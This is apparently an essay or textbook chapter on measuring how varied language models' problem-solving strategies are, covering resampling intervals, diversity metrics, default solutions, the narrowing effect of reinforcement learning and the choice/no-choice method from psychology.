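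Resampling individual responses instead of puzzles would make the interval too narrow. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on a measure of how differently two models distribute their answers (defined in the section on comparing profiles). The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.36, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.41 from resampling puzzles and 0.36 to 0.38 from resampling responses.

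When two models answer the same problems, each draw should keep both models' responses to a problem together. Some problems lead almost any model to call tools, and pairing removes that shared variation from the difference between the models. In Miller's example, two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his formula gives a half.

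Resampling can't make up for having very few problems, because it only reuses the existing ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard intervals based on the normal distribution are also unreliable in small evaluations, and proposes Bayesian models instead. None of these intervals account for coding errors, which need the corrections described earlier.

### Strategies that never appear

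If a strategy never appears, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. It is better to calculate how common the strategy could be and still plausibly go unseen. If its true share is p, the chance of missing it in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For example, if 1,000 independent responses include no refusals to answer, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below about 0.3%.

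That bound is too low for 20 runs on each of 50 problems. Using the effective sample of 95 gives about 3.2%, but the researcher has to guess r, since a strategy that never appeared provides no data on r. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also warns that using an effective sample size in formulas like this one is only a rough approximation.

A safer bound treats each problem as one observation. None of the 50 problems produced the strategy in 20 runs, so at most about 6% of similar problems would produce it at least once in 20 runs. The strategy's share of all responses can't be higher than that, however correlated the runs on the same problem are.

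Researchers who report rare behaviour need to specify whether they are counting problems or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the published figures don't include the number of such responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

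### Comparing two profiles

Three measures are useful for summarising and comparing profiles. Here are two invented ones:

| | Direct answer | Stepwise solution | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Model F | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The *effective number of strategies* is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For model E, this is 1 / (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09), or 2.6, and for model F it is 2.2. A model that used three strategies equally often would score 3, and a model that always used the same one would score 1.

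*Entropy* is the sum of −s log₂ s over the shares s. It is 1.49 bits for model E and 1.30 for model F. Entropy gives more weight to rare strategies than the effective number does. Dividing it by its maximum, log₂ 3 = 1.58, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where E scores 0.94 and F scores 0.82.

Both measures show how varied a profile is, but not which strategies it contains. A model with 60% direct answers and 10% tool calls would get the same scores as F. *Total variation distance* compares the shares directly, by taking half the sum of their absolute differences. For E and F, it is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, so 30% of E's responses would have to change category to produce F's profile.

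In small samples, chance inflates this distance. If a model uses each of two strategies half the time, the distance between two independent batches of 20 responses from it will be about 0.125 on average. Researchers should therefore check that the distance between two models is larger than the distance between batches from the same model. Small samples bias entropy downward instead, because they tend to miss rare strategies and make a model look less varied than it is.

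### Variation within problems and between them

A model that calls a tool in half its runs on every problem has the same pooled profile as a model that always calls one on half the problems and never on the rest. In both cases, the effective number of strategies is 2. On any single problem, though, the first model switches unpredictably between two strategies, while the second uses only one and may be choosing it to suit the problem.

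To separate the two kinds of variation, researchers can measure variety on each problem and then average. Squaring the observed shares makes a model look too consistent when there are only a few runs per problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a formula that avoids this. If n_s of n responses to a problem use strategy s, the chance that two different responses match is

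C = Σ n_s(n_s − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For three stepwise solutions and two tool calls, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4, while summing the squared shares gives 0.52. Researchers should average C over problems and then take the reciprocal of the average, because a single problem can give odd results, such as 2.5 effective strategies here, when the samples contain only two.

Althoubi applied the formula to wrong answers, comparing two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

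The distance between two models also depends on whether their profiles are pooled across problems. The two models in the first section that used a calculator on opposite halves of the multiplications have a distance of 0 between their pooled profiles, but an average distance of 1 on individual problems.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how misleading a pooled figure can be. Six models played a version of matching pennies, in which one player, Row, wants to match the other player's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. If u is the base prize, the prizes to Row and Column are:

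| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other gains nothing by favouring one action. Row should therefore play Top half the time whatever the value of k, because k doesn't affect Column's prizes. Column should play Left with probability 1/k.

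When k was 2, the models playing Row with reasoning on chose Top about half the time, as the theory predicts. But Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, and the models almost always picked whichever action was listed first. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 replies, so its 50% share came entirely from the balanced prompts.

At k = 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies, much as people did in an earlier experiment. Foster read a sample of replies from the k = 4 and k = 8 games. In every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen3.8, and from Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one".

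The models also failed when Foster simply told them to choose a letter with a given probability. With reasoning on, Gemma and Qwen3.8 picked the more likely letter in every reply when the probabilities were unequal. A tool that supplied random numbers cut Gemma's average error from 17.6 points to 0.9. But in the game, Gemma used the tool in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8.

Choices on the same prompt varied more at higher temperatures. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, the average share of its less common choice rose from 9.3% at temperature 0.25 to 31.4% at 1.25.

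### Choices made with earlier choices in view

So far each response has come from a fresh conversation. Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row with a record of their earlier ones. When told to choose each letter with equal probability, five of the six models came close to an even split, with shares between 49% and 55%. But they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, whereas independent choices would differ about half the time.

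Gemma was filling a quota for each letter rather than making independent choices. All 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent choices would produce that split in only about 12. When the target for a letter was one third, Gemma chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, again compared with about 12 expected.

For Gemma's 480 choices at equal probabilities, the formula for independent samples gives a standard error of 2.3 points, although the share didn't vary at all from one sequence to the next. The record also reduced how often the models chose the letter named first in the instruction, from 74% to 50% for Gemma and from 94% to 55% for GPT-6 Luna.

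The same could happen if a researcher put 20 problems in one conversation and counted the strategies, since a model that had just used a calculator three times would still have those uses in its context. Measuring how often a model picks a strategy for a new problem requires a separate conversation for each run. When the conversation is the subject of study, as with an agent on a long task, the whole conversation should count as one unit. Foster calculated the intervals for these experiments by resampling complete ten-choice sequences.

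## What a model can do compared with what it does by default

Suppose a model solves the earlier subset problem 20 times, always by adding up the numbers of subsets of each even size. Its strategy profile can't show whether the model lacks the one-to-one mapping method or merely favours adding. A tutor who wants to show a student the mapping needs to know which, because a better prompt can bring out the method only if the model already has it.

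A model's *default* is the strategy or solution it produces most often when nothing steers it. To find out what else it can do, researchers can ask for several methods in one response, ask for a different method after the model gives its usual one, or add a cue that rules out all but one method.

All of these tests can mislead. A model that lists two methods may be able to list more. A cue can reveal the hard part of a method. For example, a prompt that tells the model to pick one element and add it to or remove it from every subset leaves little to discover. Success shows that the model can carry out a method with that much help, but a model that fails one test may still be able to use the method.

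*ROAM-GRPO* (2026), a study of how to train models towards more varied solutions, asks a model for a different method by writing the start of its response. That opening contains the first 300 characters of the usual solution under "Method 1", followed by a heading for a second, genuinely different method, and the model has to continue from there.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) asked three models to prove 38 competition results, cueing them with a proof sketch of at most 25 words. The sketch described either the reference proof or an alternative, and each model tried each result three times with each kind of sketch. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 109 of 114 attempts with the reference sketch and 111 with the alternative, Claude Opus 4.8 in 88 and 82, and Muse Spark 1.2 in 58 and 66. So the models could work from either sketch about equally well. But any valid proof counted, so the models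 may have ignored the sketch in some successful attempts. The alternative proofs also came from AI, so the results don't show how models would do with methods that no model comes up with.

### Four models asked for several methods

In *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for several methods at once. They took 80 problems from American high-school competitions and collected the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They sorted these solutions into 217 families, about 2.7 per problem.

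Two solutions belong to the same family if they share a decisive move, the step that determines the form of the argument, even if they differ in algebra, order of calculation or explanation. For example, one problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One can put the leftover cube on top of each tower, which gives every arrangement of all nine cubes exactly once, so the answer is 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. A solution that instead splits the towers by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560 belongs to a different family.

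Deciding whether two solutions use the same strategy is still a matter of judgement. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by starting with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracting those that use too many of one colour. Under the coding scheme, this belongs to the same family as the three-case sum, though many mathematicians would call it a third method.

Each model received each problem once with a request for a solution and once with a request for "multiple distinct strategies". In the second condition, a problem counts as solved if at least one solution gets the right answer.

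| Model | Correct, one solution requested | Correct, several requested | Distinct valid strategies | Human families recovered (of 217) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% | 110 | 100 |

The models have similar accuracies when they give one solution, but their strategy counts differ widely. Claude also solved fewer problems when it had to give several solutions, even though it had more chances to be right. It solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several.

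Human coders did the first round, and pairs of them working on 30 of the problems agreed on 93.3% of decisions about whether a strategy was present (kappa 0.865). Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then matched 924 model solutions to the strategy families. They chose the same strategy for 85.4% of the solutions (kappa 0.805), and people settled the disagreements.

People also checked a sample of 261 solutions on which the AI coders had agreed, and chose the same strategy for 84.7% of them. At that rate, a person would change roughly a hundred of the unreviewed labels. Some changes would cancel out in the totals, but the labels are still too unreliable for the difference between DeepSeek's 152 strategies and GPT's 151 to be meaningful.

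### Many people against one request

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models produce a narrower range of strategies than people, but the 217 human families pool everyone who posted a solution, while each model got one request per problem. The gap disappears if we pool the four models too. Together they recovered 175 of the human families and added 50 valid strategies that weren't among the website's solutions, for a total of 225. A fairer comparison would ask individual competitors for several solutions to each problem in one sitting.

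The puzzle study by Wang and colleagues has the same difficulty. On an entropy scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.82 and three frontier models scored 0.29 to 0.48. But the human figure comes from 104 people who each solved a puzzle once, while each model figure comes from one model that solved it a hundred times. A person who repeated a puzzle a hundred times might well be as predictable as a model.

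Together, the models missed 42 of the human strategies. Fifteen of those were in geometry, where the models recovered 72% of the strategy families, compared with 97% in algebra. These 42 are good candidates for methods the models lack. Giving each model the decisive move and asking it to finish would help distinguish methods it lacks from methods it could use but left out.

Asking a model only once also underestimates how many strategies it will list. Yang and colleagues repeated the request for several strategies two more times on 20 of the problems, which have 55 human families. The number of distinct strategies, summed over the four models, rose from 144 to 167 and then to 177. DeepSeek's count of human families rose from 28 to 38, and the final counts for Gemini, GPT and Claude were 39, 35 and 30. The gains were shrinking, but three runs are too few to tell where they would stop.

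Another problem is that the researchers asked for "multiple" strategies without setting a number, so a model that gave only two had done what it was told. Claude gave 110 strategies, about 1.4 per problem, and might have given more if asked for at least four. The counts also don't show which strategy each model uses by default, because the researchers used the single-solution condition mainly to measure accuracy.

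Both AI coders belong to model families being evaluated, and Gemini ranked first. If a coder distinguishes solutions from its own family more easily, it would count more strategies for those models. Human review reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Recalling solutions from training could also raise every model's score, since the competition problems and their solutions have been online for years.

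### One default among several solutions

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested the same question on problems where a program can list every valid solution. Their symbolic task is to match five entities one-to-one with five values, and exclusions such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six valid assignments. They also took 48 logic-grid puzzles, such as matching houses to owners, nationalities and sports, and removed clues until each puzzle had two to four solutions. They prompted six open-weight models 32 times on each problem and told them that any valid solution would do.

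Every model tended to repeat one solution to a problem. On symbolic problems with six solutions, a model that chose evenly would still give its most frequent solution about 26% of the time by chance. The six models exceeded that by 28 to 47 percentage points. Any two models also had the same most frequent solution on 63% to 91% of the symbolic problems, compared with about 30% expected if one of them chose evenly.

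To test whether the models could produce the other solutions, Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one. Without these facts, the three models they studied most closely gave the rarest solution to problems with six solutions only 4% to 10% of the time. With the facts, they produced the intended solution 95% to 100% of the time, however rare it had been. Two models added later each succeeded on all 2,304 of their requests with the added facts.

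The cue makes the problem easier, especially with six solutions, where half of the targets needed more than one added fact. But even without the cue, four of the models covered 56% to 75% of the solution sets by their second answer when asked only for a different solution.

This study counts final solutions, not the methods used to reach them. A model could reach all six assignments by the same search, or reach one assignment by several methods. The near-perfect success with cues therefore doesn't show that a model can switch strategies as reliably. Producing another assignment takes the same skills as producing the default, but producing another proof may take a theorem that the model has never learned. The study's design can still be applied to strategies. Researchers who find a strategy in 4% of free responses should also measure how often the model succeeds with it when the problem calls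 for only that strategy.

### Predicting the default

If a model can give every solution, something other than ability must determine which one it gives most often. Hou and Tang suggest that models behave as if they searched in a fixed order and reported the first solution they found.

In a small invented example, Ann, Ben and Cal each need a different one of three time slots, and Cal can't take slot 3, which leaves four valid timetables. A search that goes through the names in order puts Ann in slot 1 and Ben in slot 2. That leaves only slot 3 for Cal, so the search backtracks and ends with Ann 1, Ben 3, Cal 2. A search that starts with whoever has the fewest options puts Cal in slot 1 and ends with Ann 2, Ben 3, Cal 1. If the prompt lists the slots as 3, 2, 1, the second search ends with Ann 3, Ben 1, Cal 2 instead.

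The researchers noticed in earlier data that models' answers matched the fewest-options search better than the name-order search. They wrote 48 new problems, showed each in four versions, and fixed the predictions before generating any answers. Where the two searches predicted different solutions, all six models gave more responses matching the fewest-options prediction than the name-order prediction, by 26 to 45 points. The fewest-options prediction was also the most common valid answer in 63% to 69% of the versions, while a uniform random guess would be right about 21% of the time.

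The rule describes the models' outputs, which they may compute in some other way. In these problems, the entity with the fewest options is also the one that the exclusions mention most often. When Hou and Tang separated the two by repeating some facts, all four models they tested followed the number of options. When they used an either-or fact instead, only the two gpt-oss models clearly did. In a fitted mixture, the search procedures they considered account for 52% to 80% of the answers, and the rest look like an even choice.

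Changing the order in the prompt changes the default, as the explanation predicts. Reversing the lists of values in the logic-grid puzzles raised the share of the solution predicted for the new order by 30 to 52 points. Shuffling the presentation for every request therefore increases the variety of answers. The effective number of solutions, as a percentage of all valid ones, rose by 28 to 43 points on the symbolic task and 13 to 31 on the grids, nearly always without a meaningful loss of valid answers. Telling the models to choose a valid solution at random changed this percentage by −3 to +2 points on the symbolic task, which fits Foster's finding that models are bad at random choices even when told the odds.

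Wang and colleagues found something similar in frontier models. They flipped Minesweeper and Sudoku boards top to bottom, which leaves the set of solutions the same apart from position. After mapping the answers back, the total variation distance between the original and flipped versions was 0.75 to 1.00 for the three models and 0.21 for people. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 1.00, so its two sets of answers had virtually nothing in common. A model that simply took the first valid cell from the top would do the same.

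Which order matters depends on the task, though. When Hou and Tang asked for a meeting time that suited everyone, five of the six models favoured the earliest one, and shuffling the participants and their appointments made no difference. Nobody has yet tested whether shuffling the parts of a problem changes which method a model chooses. A model might favour algebra over geometry for reasons that reordering the problem wouldn't affect.

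### Habits from earlier problems

Experience can also set a default. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jugs. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After solving several problems this way, people kept using the same method even when a quicker one existed. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the long method works, but 23 − 3 is quicker. Psychologists call this habit a *mental set*, or the Einstellung effect.

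A language model's habit could come from earlier problems in the same prompt or from training. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of earlier problems by putting a related puzzle before the target puzzle. People tended to give matching answers to the two puzzles, exceeding chance by 25% of the largest possible increase. For the models, the figure was 3% to 8%. Starting with a simpler puzzle that suggested a particular line of reasoning had no clear average effect on people or models.

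This is weak evidence that models are free of mental set. One earlier puzzle is a much weaker influence than Luchins's series, and the models saw both puzzles side by side while people solved them in turn. The models also chose their default solutions so consistently that there was little variation for the first puzzle to influence. A model's own earlier answer to the same problem can have more effect. When Hou and Tang left one in the conversation, Olmo-3.1-32B gave that answer 15 to 33 percentage points more often. Its success rate when cued for the other solutions changed by less than one point, so the earlier answer changed which solution the model preferred but not its ability to produce the others.

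Habits from training have been a bigger concern. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that reasoning models replaced unusual instructions with familiar patterns, for example by turning a simple card puzzle into the harder, apparently more familiar two-card version.

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tests models and physicians on 100 medical questions that each invite a familiar but wrong response. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than usual, which would normally suggest a brain bleed and call for a scan. But the patient has anencephaly, which in this question means having no brain, so the right choice is to gather more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 75%. Three other reasoning models did about as well as the physicians, and models without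 reasoning did worse.

Shidara and colleagues add that models may be less prone to the effect than people, because the best models correctly answered 55% to 70% of the questions that most of the physicians missed. This comparison favors the models because it uses only questions that most of the physicians got wrong. A model with equally strong but different habits would still do better than the physicians on those questions. The scores are also based only on answers, so a wrong choice could come from missing knowledge or from habit.

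### Reinforcement learning and lost solutions

Much of the training for reasoning models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model generates many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. All correct answers earn the same reward, whichever method produced them, but training may still change how often the model uses each method.

Training that rewards correct answers can widen the gap between two methods that work equally well, as a simple model shows. Each method has a score z, and its probability is proportional to exp(z). Suppose that every method either always or never works, and that P is the overall chance of a correct answer. The average update then raises the score of a working method with probability p in proportion to p(1 − P). If algebra has a probability of 30%, a diagram 10%, and wrong methods the remaining 60%, algebra's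 score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 units and the diagram's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Algebra was three times as likely as the diagram and is now about 3.4 times as likely, although both always work. The lead grows with each update, and a method that the model has stopped sampling gets no reward.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for this on five kinds of task, including arithmetic, graph colouring and Python, where a program identifies which solution the model has found. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of reinforcement learning. In 14 of 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and afterwards as few as 22.

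*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a similar drop for a Qwen2.5 model on six sets of mathematics problems, but it relies on automatic measures that can mistake different wording for a different method. *DyJR* (2026), which tests another remedy, uses a judge instead and warns that its count includes coherent strategies that lead to wrong answers.

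d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models and found them accurate and narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its graph colourings right, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unfound. These models differ from small ones in much more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show what made them narrow.

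Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, asked whether training destroys the lost solutions or only stops the model from starting them. They used Countdown, a task in which a model combines numbers to reach a target. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, it can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − (7 + 5). They grouped solutions by the first number and operation, so both of these belong to "4 ×". Between steps 50 and 275 of training, Qwen2.5-3B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

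In 320 attempts, the later model produced no solutions from 28 groups that had appeared at step 50. Given only the first number and operation, it completed a solution in the group 52.9% of the time, slightly more than the earlier model's 47.5%. A model that never uses a solution in 320 attempts rarely chooses it, but may still be able to carry it out well.

Asking the model for a different method would not have revealed this ability, since doing so only raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.5%. Hou and Tang had much more success with a similar request, perhaps because their models had general training in following instructions, while this one was trained on a single task.

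Zhou and Li also give an example of a model choosing between solution methods. Henry wanted to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and has 110 left. The problem is to find how many he baked last year. A solver can work backwards (110 + 5 − 15 = 100, and half of that is 50) or solve the equation (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After the training, it used the equation in 53 of 64 attempts and never worked backwards.

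Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of strategies a model uses. OLMo-3 7B went through supervised training on example solutions, then training on preferred and rejected answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Over these stages, its accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the entropy of its first calculations, a measure of their variety, hardly changed (1.19 to 1.14). In the Qwen model, which had gone straight to reinforcement learning, entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74. On their puzzles, Hou and Tang found that the OLMo model already had strong defaults after supervised training and that reinforcement learning made no clear difference to them. Both results come from the same series of models, so they are closer to one exception than two.

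Narrowing most likely depends on where reinforcement learning starts and what it rewards. A model can become more accurate without narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model discovered and kept training on all of them equally, which improved both accuracy and variety.

### When one default is enough

A narrow default does no harm when the solutions are equally good and the user needs only one. Someone who wants a meeting time may be happy with the earliest slot every time, and a company that audits its software will want the same input to give the same result. More variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hou and Tang gave models the candidate meeting times in random order, the answers became more varied, but four of the six models lost too many valid answers.

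A model's default solution is a problem when the user needs a different one. A student who has started a geometric proof needs help with that proof, even if the model usually uses coordinates. If thousands of people ask the same model to choose a restaurant table or a travel date, a single default gives them all the same choice. A second solution is a useful check only if it can avoid the first one's errors. Two methods that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, are both wrong 1% of the time, but repeating one method can repeat the same error.

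Being narrow can help or hurt a model, depending on how people use it. Zhou and Li's later Countdown model was more than five times as likely as the earlier one to be right on a single attempt. But when each model had 256 attempts per problem and a program picked out any correct answer, the earlier model solved 59.6% of the problems and the later one 38.5%.

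## Comparing strategies fairly when the model chooses where to use them

Suppose a model solves 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, choosing whether to answer each directly or work in steps.

| | Direct answers | Correct | Stepwise solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Hard problems | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| All problems | 100 | 83 (83%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

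Direct answers look better overall, even though stepwise solutions do better on both the easy and the hard problems. The model gives most of its direct answers on easy problems, which raises their average, an effect psychologists call a *selection effect*.

Splitting the problems by difficulty removes the distortion here only if the problems within each group are alike. The model may answer a hard problem directly when it recognises it, in which case 20% overstates how accurate direct answers would be on other hard problems. Or it may answer directly when it can't find a way to solve the problem, in which case direct answers might do better than 20% on the others. Researchers can't split the problems by a property that nobody has measured, but they can assign the strategy themselves instead of letting the model choose.

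### The choice/no-choice method

Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, introduced a way of doing this with people. Their participants, aged about 20 or 70, multiplied multidigit numbers in their heads, with pencil and paper, or with a calculator. The *choice/no-choice method* works as follows:

1. Participants solve a set of problems and choose a strategy for each one. This shows how often they use each strategy, and where.
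2. They solve the same problems, or closely matched ones, once with each strategy imposed throughout. Everyone now uses every strategy on every problem, so no strategy benefits from easier work.
3. The researcher checks whether the strategies people chose were the ones that worked best for them when imposed.

Differences in speed and accuracy between strategies best predicted how often people chose each one on a given problem. Features of the problem also influenced their choices. People performed better when they could choose a strategy than when they could not. These results held for both age groups.

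Letting people choose their strategy can hide part of the difference in accuracy between strategies. Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*, gave 162 Dutch sixth graders divisions such as 850 ÷ 25. The children first chose whether to write anything down, then did one matched set in their heads and another on paper. When they could choose, they got 60% right in their heads and 66% on paper. When they couldn't, they got 53% and 66%, so selection had hidden more than half of the 13-point gap.

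When they were free to choose, the children used mental calculation on 29% of the problems and got about 64% right overall, no better than when they had to write everything down. The problems they chose to do mentally took 27 seconds on average, compared with 47 for matched problems on paper. But the weaker half of the children were less accurate when they chose mental calculation, getting 40% right, compared with 50% on matched problems where they had to write. The stronger half got 73% right mentally and 69% in writing.

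Fagginger Auer also scored individual choices. A choice counted as good if the chosen strategy was the only one that had given the right answer when imposed, or the faster one if both had. Excluding the 34% of cases where both had failed, 62% of choices were good.

That is a low score, but even perfect choices would have scored well below 100%, because each child tried each imposed strategy only once per problem. Suppose a child has a 70% chance of being right on paper and a 50% chance in her head, so she should always write. Only her written answer will be right on 35% of problems (0.7 × 0.5), and only her mental answer on 15% (0.3 × 0.5). Always writing would therefore score only 70% (35 out of 50) on the problems where exactly one strategy works.

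In a 2009 review of the method, *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*, Luwel, Onghena and colleagues noted that single problems are unreliable and criticised broad categories that contain several strategies. Written and mental calculation in the Dutch study are examples of such categories. When the children chose freely, 55% of their written solutions used one particular algorithm, compared with 14% of their mental ones. The gap between written and mental calculation therefore partly reflects which algorithms the children used.

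Another criticism is that the method usually allows only two or three strategies, and the best one may not be among them. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* (Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues, 2018) instead had children choose from a longer list, based on what other children had reported doing when nothing restricted them. A longer list is more realistic, but researchers need a separate no-choice condition for each strategy to measure how well it works.

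### Free and forced runs of a language model

The method suits language models well because they don't get tired and, if every run starts a new conversation, nothing carries over from earlier runs. The researcher can therefore use exactly the same problems in every condition, running the model once with a free choice of strategy and once with each strategy imposed. Everything else stays fixed, and ideally the researcher repeats the whole set several times.

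A coder then needs to check whether the forced responses follow the instruction, because a model told to answer directly may still write out steps or work through them in a hidden trace. Discarding the responses that don't follow it can bring back the selection effect. If the model writes steps mainly on the hardest problems, the remaining direct answers will be on easier ones. It is safer to report the accuracy of all runs under each instruction, together with the share that followed it.

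To score the model's choices, the researcher compares its accuracy in the free run with its accuracy under the best single strategy. If forced runs on the 200 problems confirm the percentages in the table, always answering directly would give 55% and always working in steps 80%. In the free run the model got 147 right, or 73.5%, so it would have lost 6.5 points by choosing for itself. The model sensibly worked in steps more often on harder problems, but it would have done better to work in steps on every problem.

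The free run can also be compared with the best strategy for each problem. If another model scores 74% in the free run, 70% with its best single strategy and 80% with the best strategy for each problem, its choices gained 4 of the 10 points it could have gained by picking the best strategy every time.

Accuracy in the free run also depends on execution, since a model may carry out a strategy better when it chose the strategy itself. To score choice alone, the researcher can look up how often the strategy chosen for each problem succeeded on that problem when the model was required to use it, then average those rates.

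The same runs can show whether forcing a strategy changes how well it works. On problems where the model works in steps anyway, an instruction to do so should make little difference. It made little difference for the Dutch children, who got 66% right where they had chosen to write and 68% on matched problems where writing was compulsory. If a model did much worse under instruction, its forced runs would not reliably show how well the strategy works when the model picks it unprompted.

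### Why perfect choice looks better than it is

Accuracy with the best strategy for each problem is hard to measure. Suppose two strategies each have a 50% chance of success on every problem, so choosing between them can't help. With one run of each, at least one will be right on 75% of the problems, and a researcher who credits whichever strategy succeeded will find a 25-point gain that doesn't exist. If the researcher instead runs each strategy four times and picks the one that succeeded more often, the apparent accuracy is still 64%, and with 16 runs it is 57%. Adding strategies increases the error, and six such strategies with one run each would have an apparent accuracy of 98%.

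*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of several responses is right from the accuracy of a system that must choose one. In the example with two strategies, these are 75% and 50%.

One solution is to pick the best strategy for each problem using half of the runs and score that strategy on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for a related choice, how many answers a small model should generate before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number of answers for each problem seemed to add 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. On a slightly shorter list of options, scoring with separate samples lowered the result by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and another check estimated the overstatement at 4 to 5 points.

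Researchers who choose between models have the same difficulty. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one of two models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which single response from each model the researchers kept. That 2.8-point difference is far larger than the estimated 0.58 points a system could gain by picking the better model for each problem.

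*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) estimates how much of such a gain is luck by "re-dealing" stored responses and measuring the gap that appears without real specialisation. This reproduced much of the apparent gain for models that differed only by light extra training. Stronger training on different datasets did produce specialists that the tests could detect.

Even a real gain may be impossible to achieve. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that when different options succeed on different problems, there may still be no rule that can pick the right option before seeing the answers. But the failure of one rule doesn't prove that every rule would fail.

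### Imposed reasoning styles

*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) imposed five styles of written reasoning on 15 open models: ordinary step-by-step reasoning, very short notes, symbolic sketches, a branching search, and a search with backtracking. Step-by-step reasoning did best on school mathematics in small, medium and large models, and sketches did best on logic questions. The search styles had their largest advantage on competition mathematics and a number puzzle, but only in large models.

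The comparison used the same questions for every style, at temperature zero, so easier questions can't explain the differences. But the prompts differed in more than style. In the published samples, the prompt for short notes includes more than 20 worked examples, while the one for step-by-step reasoning has none. The instructions also conflict with some of the styles. All five prompts include an instruction to show all work, and the one for short notes also includes a request for "detailed reasoning".

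The accuracy figures may also reflect how well the models followed the answer format. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the medium-sized models scored just over 6% with their best style. The sample question has five options, so random guessing should score about 20%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scoring program often failed to find a usable answer, although Guo and colleagues attribute them to the models' limited knowledge. The prompts asked for a "final numerical answer" when the options were letters, and the researchers report that smaller models often ignored the required format.

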